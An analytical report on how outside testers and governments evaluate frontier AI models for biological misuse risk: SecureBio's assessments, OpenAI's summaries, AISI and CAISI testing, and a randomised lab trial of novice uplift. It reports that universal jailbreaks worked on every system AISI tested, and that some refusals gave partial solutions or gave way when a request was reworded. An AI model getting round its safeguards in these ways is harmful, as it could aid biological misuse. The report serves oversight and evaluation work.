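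| Report summary scores only | Done for the knowledge tests; ABC-Bench and ABLE have results for each task |
| Keep a private holdout set | SecureBio's word |
| Accept no payment that depends on the result | SecureBio's word |
| Let no developer remove unfavourable findings | Both accounts include such findings, but readers cannot see what was taken out |

Summary scores are meant to stop a developer from working out which questions its model failed and training it to pass them. SecureBio also withholds the answers to the private tests it runs for developers, and forbids firms to train on any of its material. It puts unique strings of text in its tests so that it can search for leaked copies.

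In April OpenAI described the SecureBio virology questions it ran as "fully held-out", which normally means its models had not trained on them. The questions can't come from SecureBio's own holdout set, because nobody outside SecureBio sees that set. OpenAI reports its own scores, so either it has the answers or someone marks the test for it. The system card does not specify which.

SecureBio regularly compares scores on holdout questions with scores on other questions, which would help show whether any questions had leaked, but neither the main text of the GPT-5.5 report nor the summary on GPT-5.6 Sol gives the results. A small holdout set would also make leaks harder to detect. If it had 50 questions and a model got half of them right, chance could shift the score by about 14 percentage points either way, so only a large leak would be visible.

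SecureBio has committed to publishing only when disclosure is "appropriate" and when it considers a separate report necessary and helpful for transparency. These conditions are reasonable for an organisation that handles dangerous information, but they mean that a missing report could reflect a security concern, a decision that OpenAI's account was sufficient, or no assessment at all.

### OpenAI's account of the same work

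OpenAI's summary of the GPT-5.5 assessment is fair on the main point. It includes the warning about expert planning and the caveat that SecureBio had not systematically tested the safeguards against jailbreaks. One sentence, copied closely from SecureBio, keeps the words "we found", so a reader could mistake the finding for OpenAI's own.

For GPT-5.5, these facts appear in SecureBio's report but not in OpenAI's summary of it:

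- the scores from SecureBio's own runs, all of which OpenAI left out
- the refusals that came with partial solutions, which OpenAI mentions only as a high refusal rate that limited the analysis
- the effect of rewording on some refusals
- the scientists' mistaken or unsupported answers from the model, and the time they spent with it
- the three earlier OpenAI models that did better on the World-Class Bio questions they answered
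- one expert who did better than the model on World-Class Bio, though on only two questions, whereas OpenAI wrote that the model exceeded all expert scores

The second of these is the most important. SecureBio's report shows that refusals were sometimes not final, though a reader of OpenAI's summary would assume they were.

OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the scores on all four knowledge tests and SecureBio's judgement that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. OpenAI's summary of the assessment in the system card omits the BioTIER result, although elsewhere in the card OpenAI calls the model's safeguards its "most robust yet". SecureBio ran BioTIER after the limited release, so the result may have arrived too late to include in the card, which came out on 9 July.

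OpenAI also left out a fact in its own favour. It reported that the railfree model had set a record on the DNA-screening task, but not that the launch version refused to attempt it. So not all the omissions favour the company, and some may come from condensing a long report into a few paragraphs. A reader who has only the summary can't tell which omissions favour the company and which don't.

OpenAI's account has more detail than SecureBio's short post in a few places. For example, SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original performance when it rebuilt published biological AI tools from scientific papers. OpenAI gives 85% for the railfree version and 82% for GPT-5.5, so the version meant for launch was apparently no better at this than its predecessor.

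OpenAI uses its own thresholds to decide whether a model is fit for release. SecureBio sets no pass mark and does not make that judgment. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI treats both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

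SecureBio's main concern was with experts, so it bears more on the Critical threshold. For that threshold, OpenAI relies on outside testing, red-teaming and three design tests of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the level that would cause concern on all three tests, but OpenAI had changed that level for two of them since April. It lowered the level from 50% to 30% on a test of predicting whether proteins will bind, and raised it from 80% to 90% on a test of designing DNA. It cited a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of its own staff. The changes show how much of the final judgement remains with the developer, though they don't suggest that OpenAI was trying to make the model look safer, since one made a test stricter and the other made a test more lenient.

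### When every model beats the experts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that question tests provide little evidence about real weapon-making once models have saturated them. A test is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes one strong model from another, or a worrying model from a harmless one.

OpenAI accepts part of this. It uses four tests of laboratory knowledge to decide whether a model is High, and GPT-5.6 models passed the mark on three. OpenAI acknowledges that two of those three may be saturated, because the new models scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 and the difference could be noise. The best GPT-5.6 score on one of the two was only 48%, so a test can stop being informative well below 100%, perhaps because the remaining questions are unclear or have disputed answers.

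The more serious objection is that a high score is not strong evidence of danger, because building a weapon takes more than knowledge. Question tests are better at ruling danger out, but the VCT can no longer do that now that all flagship models score higher than the average virologist.

On the fourth of OpenAI's tests, which covers mistakes in common published laboratory procedures, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5%, below the 54% that OpenAI uses as its expert mark. The same model beat every specialist on SecureBio's questions, which sound harder. The two tests use different formats and different experts, so a claim that a model "outperforms experts" may depend a good deal on how the questions were written and graded.

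SecureBio's staff have responded mainly by building other kinds of test. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. ABC-Bench and ABLE are part of that shift because they require the model to do the work, not just answer questions about it. World-Class Bio is an attempt to write questions hard enough to separate the newest models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored nine points higher on it than GPT-5.5, which suggests that the questions are hard enough for now.

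None of these tests involves a person doing laboratory work. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an article about how governments should prepare for dangerous biological capabilities, SecureBio acknowledges that biological harm depends on physical work. It therefore expects danger to grow along a spectrum of uplift, with no single clear line. Only a laboratory trial can directly measure how much a model helps novices.

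The objection is weaker for experts. A trained virologist already has the hands-on skill that question tests fail to measure, and may lack only the ability to write code or use design software. SecureBio's task-based tests measure that kind of work. Its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol could help laboratory experts who have little computing experience is more worrying than another high score on the VCT. But the finding rests on the evaluators' judgement, because they did not compare experts who had the model with experts who did not.

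### Who sets the scope, and who has to act

In the same article, SecureBio complains that access varies between developers, that companies often define the scope of testing themselves, and that nothing obliges them to act on the findings. SecureBio says it controls its own methods, but the developer still controls access, as it did in the GPT-5.5 assessment.

OpenAI's summaries of the two assessments also illustrate the complaint about follow-up. They report what SecureBio found but do not describe any changes OpenAI made as a result. OpenAI may well have made some, for example to stop the model from solving a task it had just refused.

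SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or deploys. It also wants legal protection for developers that submit their models for testing and fix the problems found. The testing requirement would apply only to companies that want government business, though that probably includes most of the large ones. The legal protection would reward developers for acting on bad results, which they can currently keep private unless the evaluator publishes them.

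SecureBio would gain from both measures because they would create demand for the kind of work it does, and it offers BioTIER in the article as an example of a suitable test. Its complaint is still credible because it is criticising the companies it depends on for access.

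## Biological testing by the British and American government institutes

Unlike SecureBio, a government could force developers to submit their models for testing. Britain and the United States have not given their testing institutes that power, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) depend on developers' cooperation. AISI has published much more about its findings than CAISI has.

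### Access by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. Its main public account of the results is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. According to the report, developers give AISI access to models hosted on the developers' servers, sometimes before public release or with different safeguards. AISI often can't retrain a model or give it as much computing time as the model could use, so it warns that its tests may underestimate what models can do. The report doesn't describe any power for AISI to demand access to a model or delay its release.

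CAISI belongs to NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about its testing use the name CAISI.

CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating the earlier two. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, and in classified facilities. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because capability tests need them. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they advise CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more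 than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the tests cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, but the administration did not disclose the agreements' details. Developers take part voluntarily. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI has no permanent legal standing because Congress has not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it.

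In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for government testing. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing or clearance, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports. It does little for biological testing because the government selects models for this review by their hacking abilities. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

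The American administration has nevertheless required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report attributes this decision to the administration, not to CAISI. An institute's findings might therefore lead to a ban, but someone else would have to impose it.

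Government testers don't depend on AI companies for payment, but they do have political superiors. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His removal doesn't show that politics has influenced any test result, but it is a reason to let people outside the government check the results.

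### AISI's results in biology and chemistry

AISI reports its best models' scores relative to experts' scores. The approximate percentages in the last column below are calculated from its figures. For example, a score 60% higher than the biologists' 38% is about 61%.

| Test | What the model has to do | Experts' score | Best models' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | Answer more than 280 open-ended questions | 38% | About 61% |
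| Chemistry questions | Answer more than 280 open-ended questions | 48% | Catching up quickly, according to AISI |
| Biology troubleshooting | Explain what went wrong in an experiment | 44% | About 83% |
| Troubleshooting from images | Advise a novice who sends a picture and a question | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Above the experts since mid-2025 |
| Protocol writing | Write step-by-step laboratory instructions | No percentage given | Workable instructions since late 2024 |

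AISI privately wrote the questions in the first two rows, which cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. The best models of 2022 scored about 40% below the biologists, and models first outscored the biologists in early 2024.

Chance in the choice of questions can't explain a lead this large. AISI normally runs each question ten times and records the share of correct answers. To find the standard error, it divides the standard deviation of those shares by the square root of the number of questions. The shares lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can't be much more than 0.5, and with 280 questions the standard error is at most

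0.5 / √280 ≈ 0.03

or three percentage points. The best models lead the biologists by about 23 points.

The experts' score is less certain. AISI doesn't state in the report how many people took the test. Not all of them had doctorates, because AISI also accepted "equivalent professionals", such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know a great deal about pathogens but not have worked in a laboratory for years. The comparison therefore shows that models beat a group of well-qualified people, but not that they beat each specialist in their own field.

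#### Writing protocols

AISI asked models to write protocols, or instructions for carrying out an experiment, for biological procedures with both beneficial and harmful uses. Other AI models marked the protocols from 1 to 10, with a score below five meaning that the protocol lacks something essential and would fail. AISI then had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check that the marking scheme was sound. A model can write a protocol in seconds, while an expert needs several hours.

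AISI also ran an uplift study in which people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with an AI model as for those with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the AI group's chance of success was less than 4.7 times the internet group's. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, their odds were 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 0.52, or a success rate of 34%. If 1% of the internet group succeeded, the same ratio would give the AI group a success rate of less than 5%. AISI's report doesn't give the two success rates, so readers can't tell whether AI made success common or only a little less rare.

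Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI tested this ability in a real laboratory. AISI did test some protocols there, but it doesn't claim that the novices carried out their own, which is harder than writing workable ones.

#### Troubleshooting

The troubleshooting questions are the biology and chemistry questions about common ways experiments go wrong. A model first beat the experts on them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model that AISI tested did.

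AI models mark these answers too, and AISI says checking the quality of this marking remains a major part of its work. If the markers give higher scores to long, confident answers, for example, models might gain an advantage over experts who write briefly.

AISI based its image questions on problems that a novice would meet when following a protocol, such as contamination or a hard-to-interpret instrument reading. Until 2025 the models' advice was far worse than a doctoral student's. Their improvement matters because a beginner often can't describe a problem in words well enough to get useful help.

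Models did less well at designing plasmids, small circles of DNA that genetic engineers use. They could find the right sequences in online databases, but they struggled to finish a design and sometimes put the pieces in the wrong order. AISI still thinks AI could shorten the work from weeks to days.

AISI also mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but it gives no numbers in the report. This correlation is weak evidence of uplift on its own, since a more determined novice would probably both ask more questions and do better work.

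All these results are for models released by October 2025. They don't show how GPT-5.5 or any later model would perform, though the trend suggests that newer models would score at least as well.

### How well the safeguards held

AISI has also tested whether a determined expert can get past the safeguards on a released model. It looks for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on many kinds of harmful request. It found one for every system it tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

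AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new approach. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

This result is encouraging, but it compares two unnamed systems that may come from different companies, so it doesn't show that any one developer improved. AISI found that some recent systems still failed against simple, widely known methods. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company makes. More capable models were hardly any better at resisting attack. In a public competition covering many kinds of misuse, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance.

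AISI adds that a successful jailbreak doesn't directly measure danger, because the test counts whether the model complied, not whether a novice could use the answer. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers acknowledged that every system could still be bypassed but described "huge strides". Both statements are fair for the best-defended systems, but the claim of "huge strides" doesn't apply to models that anyone can download, since users can cheaply remove their safeguards.

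AISI argues that imperfect safeguards are still worth having because they delay misuse. Other developers will eventually build equally capable models for less money, some with weak safeguards, but the delay gives governments time to prepare their defences.

### CAISI's missing biological results

CAISI does not appear to have published biological results for any named model since it took that name in 2025. Its predecessor published results in late 2024 from joint tests of OpenAI's o1, which included biology. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

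The closest recent publication is DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI released in October 2026. Scale, which builds tests for businesses and governments, developed it with CAISI. Experts compiled its 600 questions, which all concern work that could be beneficial or harmful. Scale tried the test on about 30 models, which were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

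Scale's research lead said the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a model. The test doesn't measure that directly, because no novices take part. The scores also come from Scale, and its head of policy said the government would have to analyse them and decide what to do.

NIST runs an AI measurement consortium of about 280 organisations, which now includes a group on chemical and biological security. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST has not shared records of the consortium's earlier meetings or achievements. It is therefore hard to know what the new group will make public.

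### What readers can't see

AISI is open about much of what it leaves out of its report:

- the names of the models and their developers
- the details of high-risk tasks, and some of the methods it used for them
- the results of many other chemistry and biology tests, since it published only a selection
- most of its research on people working in laboratories, though it hopes to release more

CAISI has not disclosed the terms of its agreements, and in its May announcement it did not say which models it tested in its 40 or more evaluations or what it found.

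These omissions make it very hard to compare a government finding with a developer's claim. Readers can compare OpenAI's and AISI's accounts of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities, because OpenAI's system card has separate sections on AISI's and CAISI's tests, and AISI has published its own scores. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the hardest tasks, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

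Biological results from either institute that name a 2026 model are much harder to find. For GPT-5.5, the outside biological assessment that readers can compare with OpenAI's account is SecureBio's. OpenAI's passage on external jailbreak testing of GPT-6 Astra doesn't name the testers, so it's unclear from that passage whether AISI was among them.

### Is the secrecy justified?

The institutes have strong reasons to keep the tasks secret, since published questions could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. Secrecy may also get the institutes better access, because a company risks less by showing an unreleased model to a tester that won't publish embarrassing results.

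The case for hiding the models' names is weaker. AISI says it wants to show trends rather than rank companies, which is not a security reason. It names models when it publishes hacking results, and SecureBio has published biological scores for a named model without publishing the test questions. Security could justify not naming a model whose safeguards failed in ten minutes, since people might then seek it out, but that reason would no longer apply once the developer had fixed the weakness or withdrawn the model.

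The anonymity also makes the work less useful to the public. The UK government promises a "clear, authoritative picture" of what AI systems can do in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), but a hospital or university choosing between two models can't use that picture to find out which has the better biological safeguards.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the classified hacking tests under the June order because the head of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside can catch an error, and the same objection applies to secret biological tests.

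The Federation proposes using government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The outside assessment would add time and cost, and the public would still have to trust people it can't question, but a second group of experts would see the evidence.

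SecureBio read the unredacted chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published its conclusions in a review listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. SecureBio called this the first review of its kind. AISI and CAISI could also invite a qualified outsider to read their full biological results and state publicly whether the published summary is fair.

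The choice of outsider would matter, because the British government is also becoming a partner of the companies that AISI tests. In October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in computing, model access and technical support. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the announcement as reproduced by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes the lab as an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments. The lab is separate from AISI, and its initial work doesn't include testing the companies' models. It would have a conflict of interest if ministers later asked it to review AISI's findings on OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies are its donors.

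## A randomised laboratory trial of novices working with AI

SecureBio's tests involve no hands-on work by people, and AISI has published no figures from its studies of novices in laboratories. The largest published trial of this kind comes from Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, formerly called Panoplia Laboratories. In the summer of 2025 it gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks. About half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had the internet alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no significant difference in how many people completed the main tasks. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

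### Who ran the trial and who paid for it

Ten of the 12 authors worked at Active Site. One of the two senior authors, Luca Righetti, works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the work. The Forum is the AI companies' industry body, so those companies indirectly paid for part of it.

The funders advised on some aspects of the design but had no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board, which assessed the ethical risks of publication and authorised it. Staff at six developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, helped with design and operations. The models ran without their usual safety filters, which probably required the developers' cooperation.

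Active Site nevertheless controlled its methods and conclusions, as a third-party evaluator should. It registered its main measure of success publicly before participants started, and its analysis plan before the analysts knew who had used AI. It also published its code. These steps make it hard for anyone, including a funder, to redefine success after seeing an unwelcome result.

### How the trial worked

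Active Site recruited adults from the Boston area through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science, so many knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience. They received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing the study.

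An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including ones released during the trial. The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, but Active Site blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Neither group could ask other people for help. Four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI to study, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

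The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials they needed. After a warm-up task of measuring small amounts of liquid, they had three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. A fifth task was to measure an amount of RNA. Together, the tasks represented skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

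Participants succeeded on the main measure only if they completed all three core tasks. Staff assessed coded samples without knowing which group they came from. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, staff lowered the standard for the virus task because they had given participants too little material to meet the original one.

### Four people against five

In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. These are the numbers of people behind the published rates:

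| Task | AI group (77 people) | Internet group (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 63 | 59 |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 |
| **All three core tasks** | **4** | **5** |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was in growing cells, where a lead at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. The usual threshold is less than 5%. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded at this task with AI and 40 of 64 without it, a difference that did meet the threshold. Hong and colleagues conclude that AI improved performance on this task. They may well be right, but they tested several tasks without adjusting for the increased chance of a false positive.

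The AI group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is less decisive than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a few strong participants can put their group ahead at every step. Active Site had registered a halfway mark for each task in advance. The AI group led at three of these marks, and ten people in each group reached the fourth.

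### Why nine successes are too few

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. The AI group would have been ahead if two more of its members had succeeded.

Chance could easily hide a real effect in a trial of this size. If 4% of novices can complete the core tasks with the internet and AI doubles this to 8%, the expected result would be about three successes in the internet group and six in the AI group. But the AI group would have no more successes than the internet group nearly one time in five.

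A confidence interval shows the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. They calculate that, because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

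The trial can rule out a much larger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked 30 people with good forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists' median forecasts were 30% and 40%. If the AI group's true success rate had been 27%, about 21 successes would have been expected, and the chance of four or fewer would have been less than one in 100,000.

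### The estimate of 1.4 times

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with broad assumptions and updates them with the data. The model accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

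If 20 novices in 100 could complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28 could do it with AI, but the interval runs from 15 to 52. Under the statistical model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

The figure of 1.42 is the best single estimate from the trial, though it is less secure than the main result because the researchers chose the method after learning that success was rare. It also applies to only one task. The same model estimated the effect on the whole core sequence at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which is much smaller than the almost threefold effect that cubing 1.42 would give.

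### Why good answers did not become good laboratory work

From the first day, the AI group could use OpenAI's o3, which outscored most virologists on SecureBio's questions. Access to o3 did not help more people finish, and several explanations are plausible.

Question-and-answer tests don't measure tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising. Participants needed it to keep their samples free of contamination and to judge by eye whether cells were healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group rated it above any single AI model. A video can show how to hold an instrument, which is hard to explain in a chat.

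Experts also write the questions in these tests and include the details that matter. A novice may not know which details to mention, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. This was a problem in the DNA task, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to ask for the right ones. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less confident that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

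Some participants made little use of the models. About 40% of the AI group had no recorded image uploads, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude. But poor use can't fully explain the result, since people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. In AISI's unpublished studies, by contrast, heavier users did better.

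Novices who were making progress could also easily run out of time. They had to grow cells before they could start the virus task, and it took about 31 days for half the AI group to succeed at this, compared with 45 days for half the internet group. With a longer trial, the AI group might have had more complete successes, though the internet group would also have caught up on some tasks.

Finally, the models are old. Participants began in June 2025 with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, so they could use it for only about the last two of the eight weeks. Later models score higher on question-based tests, but this trial gives good reason not to assume that laboratory performance has risen by the same amount.

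### Earlier and later studies

The first controlled studies asked people to plan on paper. RAND, an American research institute, compared teams that had the internet with teams that also had an AI model. According to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the RAND study of 2024 had 15 teams and found no significant difference in how workable their plans for a biological attack were. The models dated from the summer of 2023. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

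OpenAI's study from the same year had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Some were given GPT-4, while a control group had only the internet. With GPT-4, the accuracy of written answers rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The study had a control group, although Gupta and colleagues describe OpenAI's evaluations as lacking them.

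More recent studies have found large gains on computer-based tasks. Novices in AISI's study had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol with AI. Scale Labs, part of the company behind DualChem, worked with SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley to test novices on difficult biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored trained experts on several tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares this result with the Active Site trial and infers that AI may help novices far more with digital analysis than with physical work. The comparison is suggestive, but the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and measures of success.

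In the study by Gupta and colleagues, Amazon tested its own unreleased model with researchers from Nemesys Insights, an outside firm. The 527 participants, who had limited scientific training, wrote attack plans for one of the four types of weapon. Some had AI from the start, some had only the internet, and others wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

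For biological weapons, the experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19% of cases, but the study found no material uplift. Under Amazon's demanding rule, uplift was material only if at least one score improved by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. The result therefore doesn't rule out a modest improvement. The study did find material uplift for radiological weapons, and Amazon reported that it had added safeguards and retested the model. Publishing that finding makes the biological result more credible, although Amazon still chose the model, the rule and the response.

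| Study | People and task | Result for biology | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams, written attack plans | No significant difference | Research institute |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students, written answers | Small gains, not significant | Developer |
| AISI, 2025 | Novices, written protocols | 4.7 times the odds of success | Government institute |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices, laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Non-profit, partly funded by industry |
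| Scale Labs, 2026 | Novices, problems on a computer | About four times as accurate | Evaluation company, non-profit and universities |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 139 people with some biology, written attack plans | No material uplift | Developer, with an outside firm |

What participants had to produce seems to affect the results at least as much as who ran the study. Independent testers and developers have each reported both large gains and none. In a trial that Anthropic ran with Claude Opus 4.5, for example, biologists with AI did nearly twice as well on a virology task as those with the internet alone.

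Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies with people had at most ten participants or were brief. OpenAI has developed a laboratory evaluation with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, but it tests how a model proposes and refines ideas for experiments, not how much the model helps a novice.

### Little help, or too small a trial?

The trial somewhat supports the view that novices gain little from AI in a laboratory. The participants had strong models without filters, free equipment and no need to hide their work. Real attackers would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate steps together, none of which the trial required. Only four people in 77 succeeded under these conditions, so AI had clearly not removed the practical obstacles for most beginners.

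This does not show that AI made no difference, because the trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably and most of the secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The trial also provides little evidence about people with more training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but nearly all their participants were close to the bottom of the experience scale.

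Both readings can be true of mid-2025 models. AI did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but it may have improved their chances somewhat. For current models, the trial is only a starting point for comparison. In METR (2026), Righetti writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. He suspects they could underestimate it, since people may take months to learn to use a model well and others may build tools that make it more useful.

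The forecasters changed their estimates only a little. Parry and colleagues asked them to estimate the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%.

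### What a repeat would need

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in such a trial. If they are right, another trial of 153 people would almost certainly find no statistically significant effect, because only about five of the 77 people in the AI group would complete the tasks.

To find how many people each group needs, let *p*₁ be the success rate with the internet and *p*₂ the rate with AI. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference, using the same 5% one-sided test that Active Site planned, the approximate number is:

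*n* = 8.57 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Starting from the 6.6% success rate in the internet group, this gives:

| True effect of AI on success | Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Three times | 19.8% | About 110 |
| Twice | 13.2% | About 350 |
| 1.4 times | 9.2% | About 1,800 |

METR puts the cost of the original trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 350 people in each group would cost about $8.7 million. The real figure would probably be lower because, according to Righetti, most of the costs are fixed. He considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, since the first trial took a team of four more than a year.

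Researchers could recruit fewer participants by choosing a measure on which more participants succeed. If half the internet group could complete a task and AI raised that to 70%, about 100 people in each group would be enough. But success at one task is weaker evidence about whether people could complete the whole sequence. A longer trial might be better, because it would let more people finish every task.

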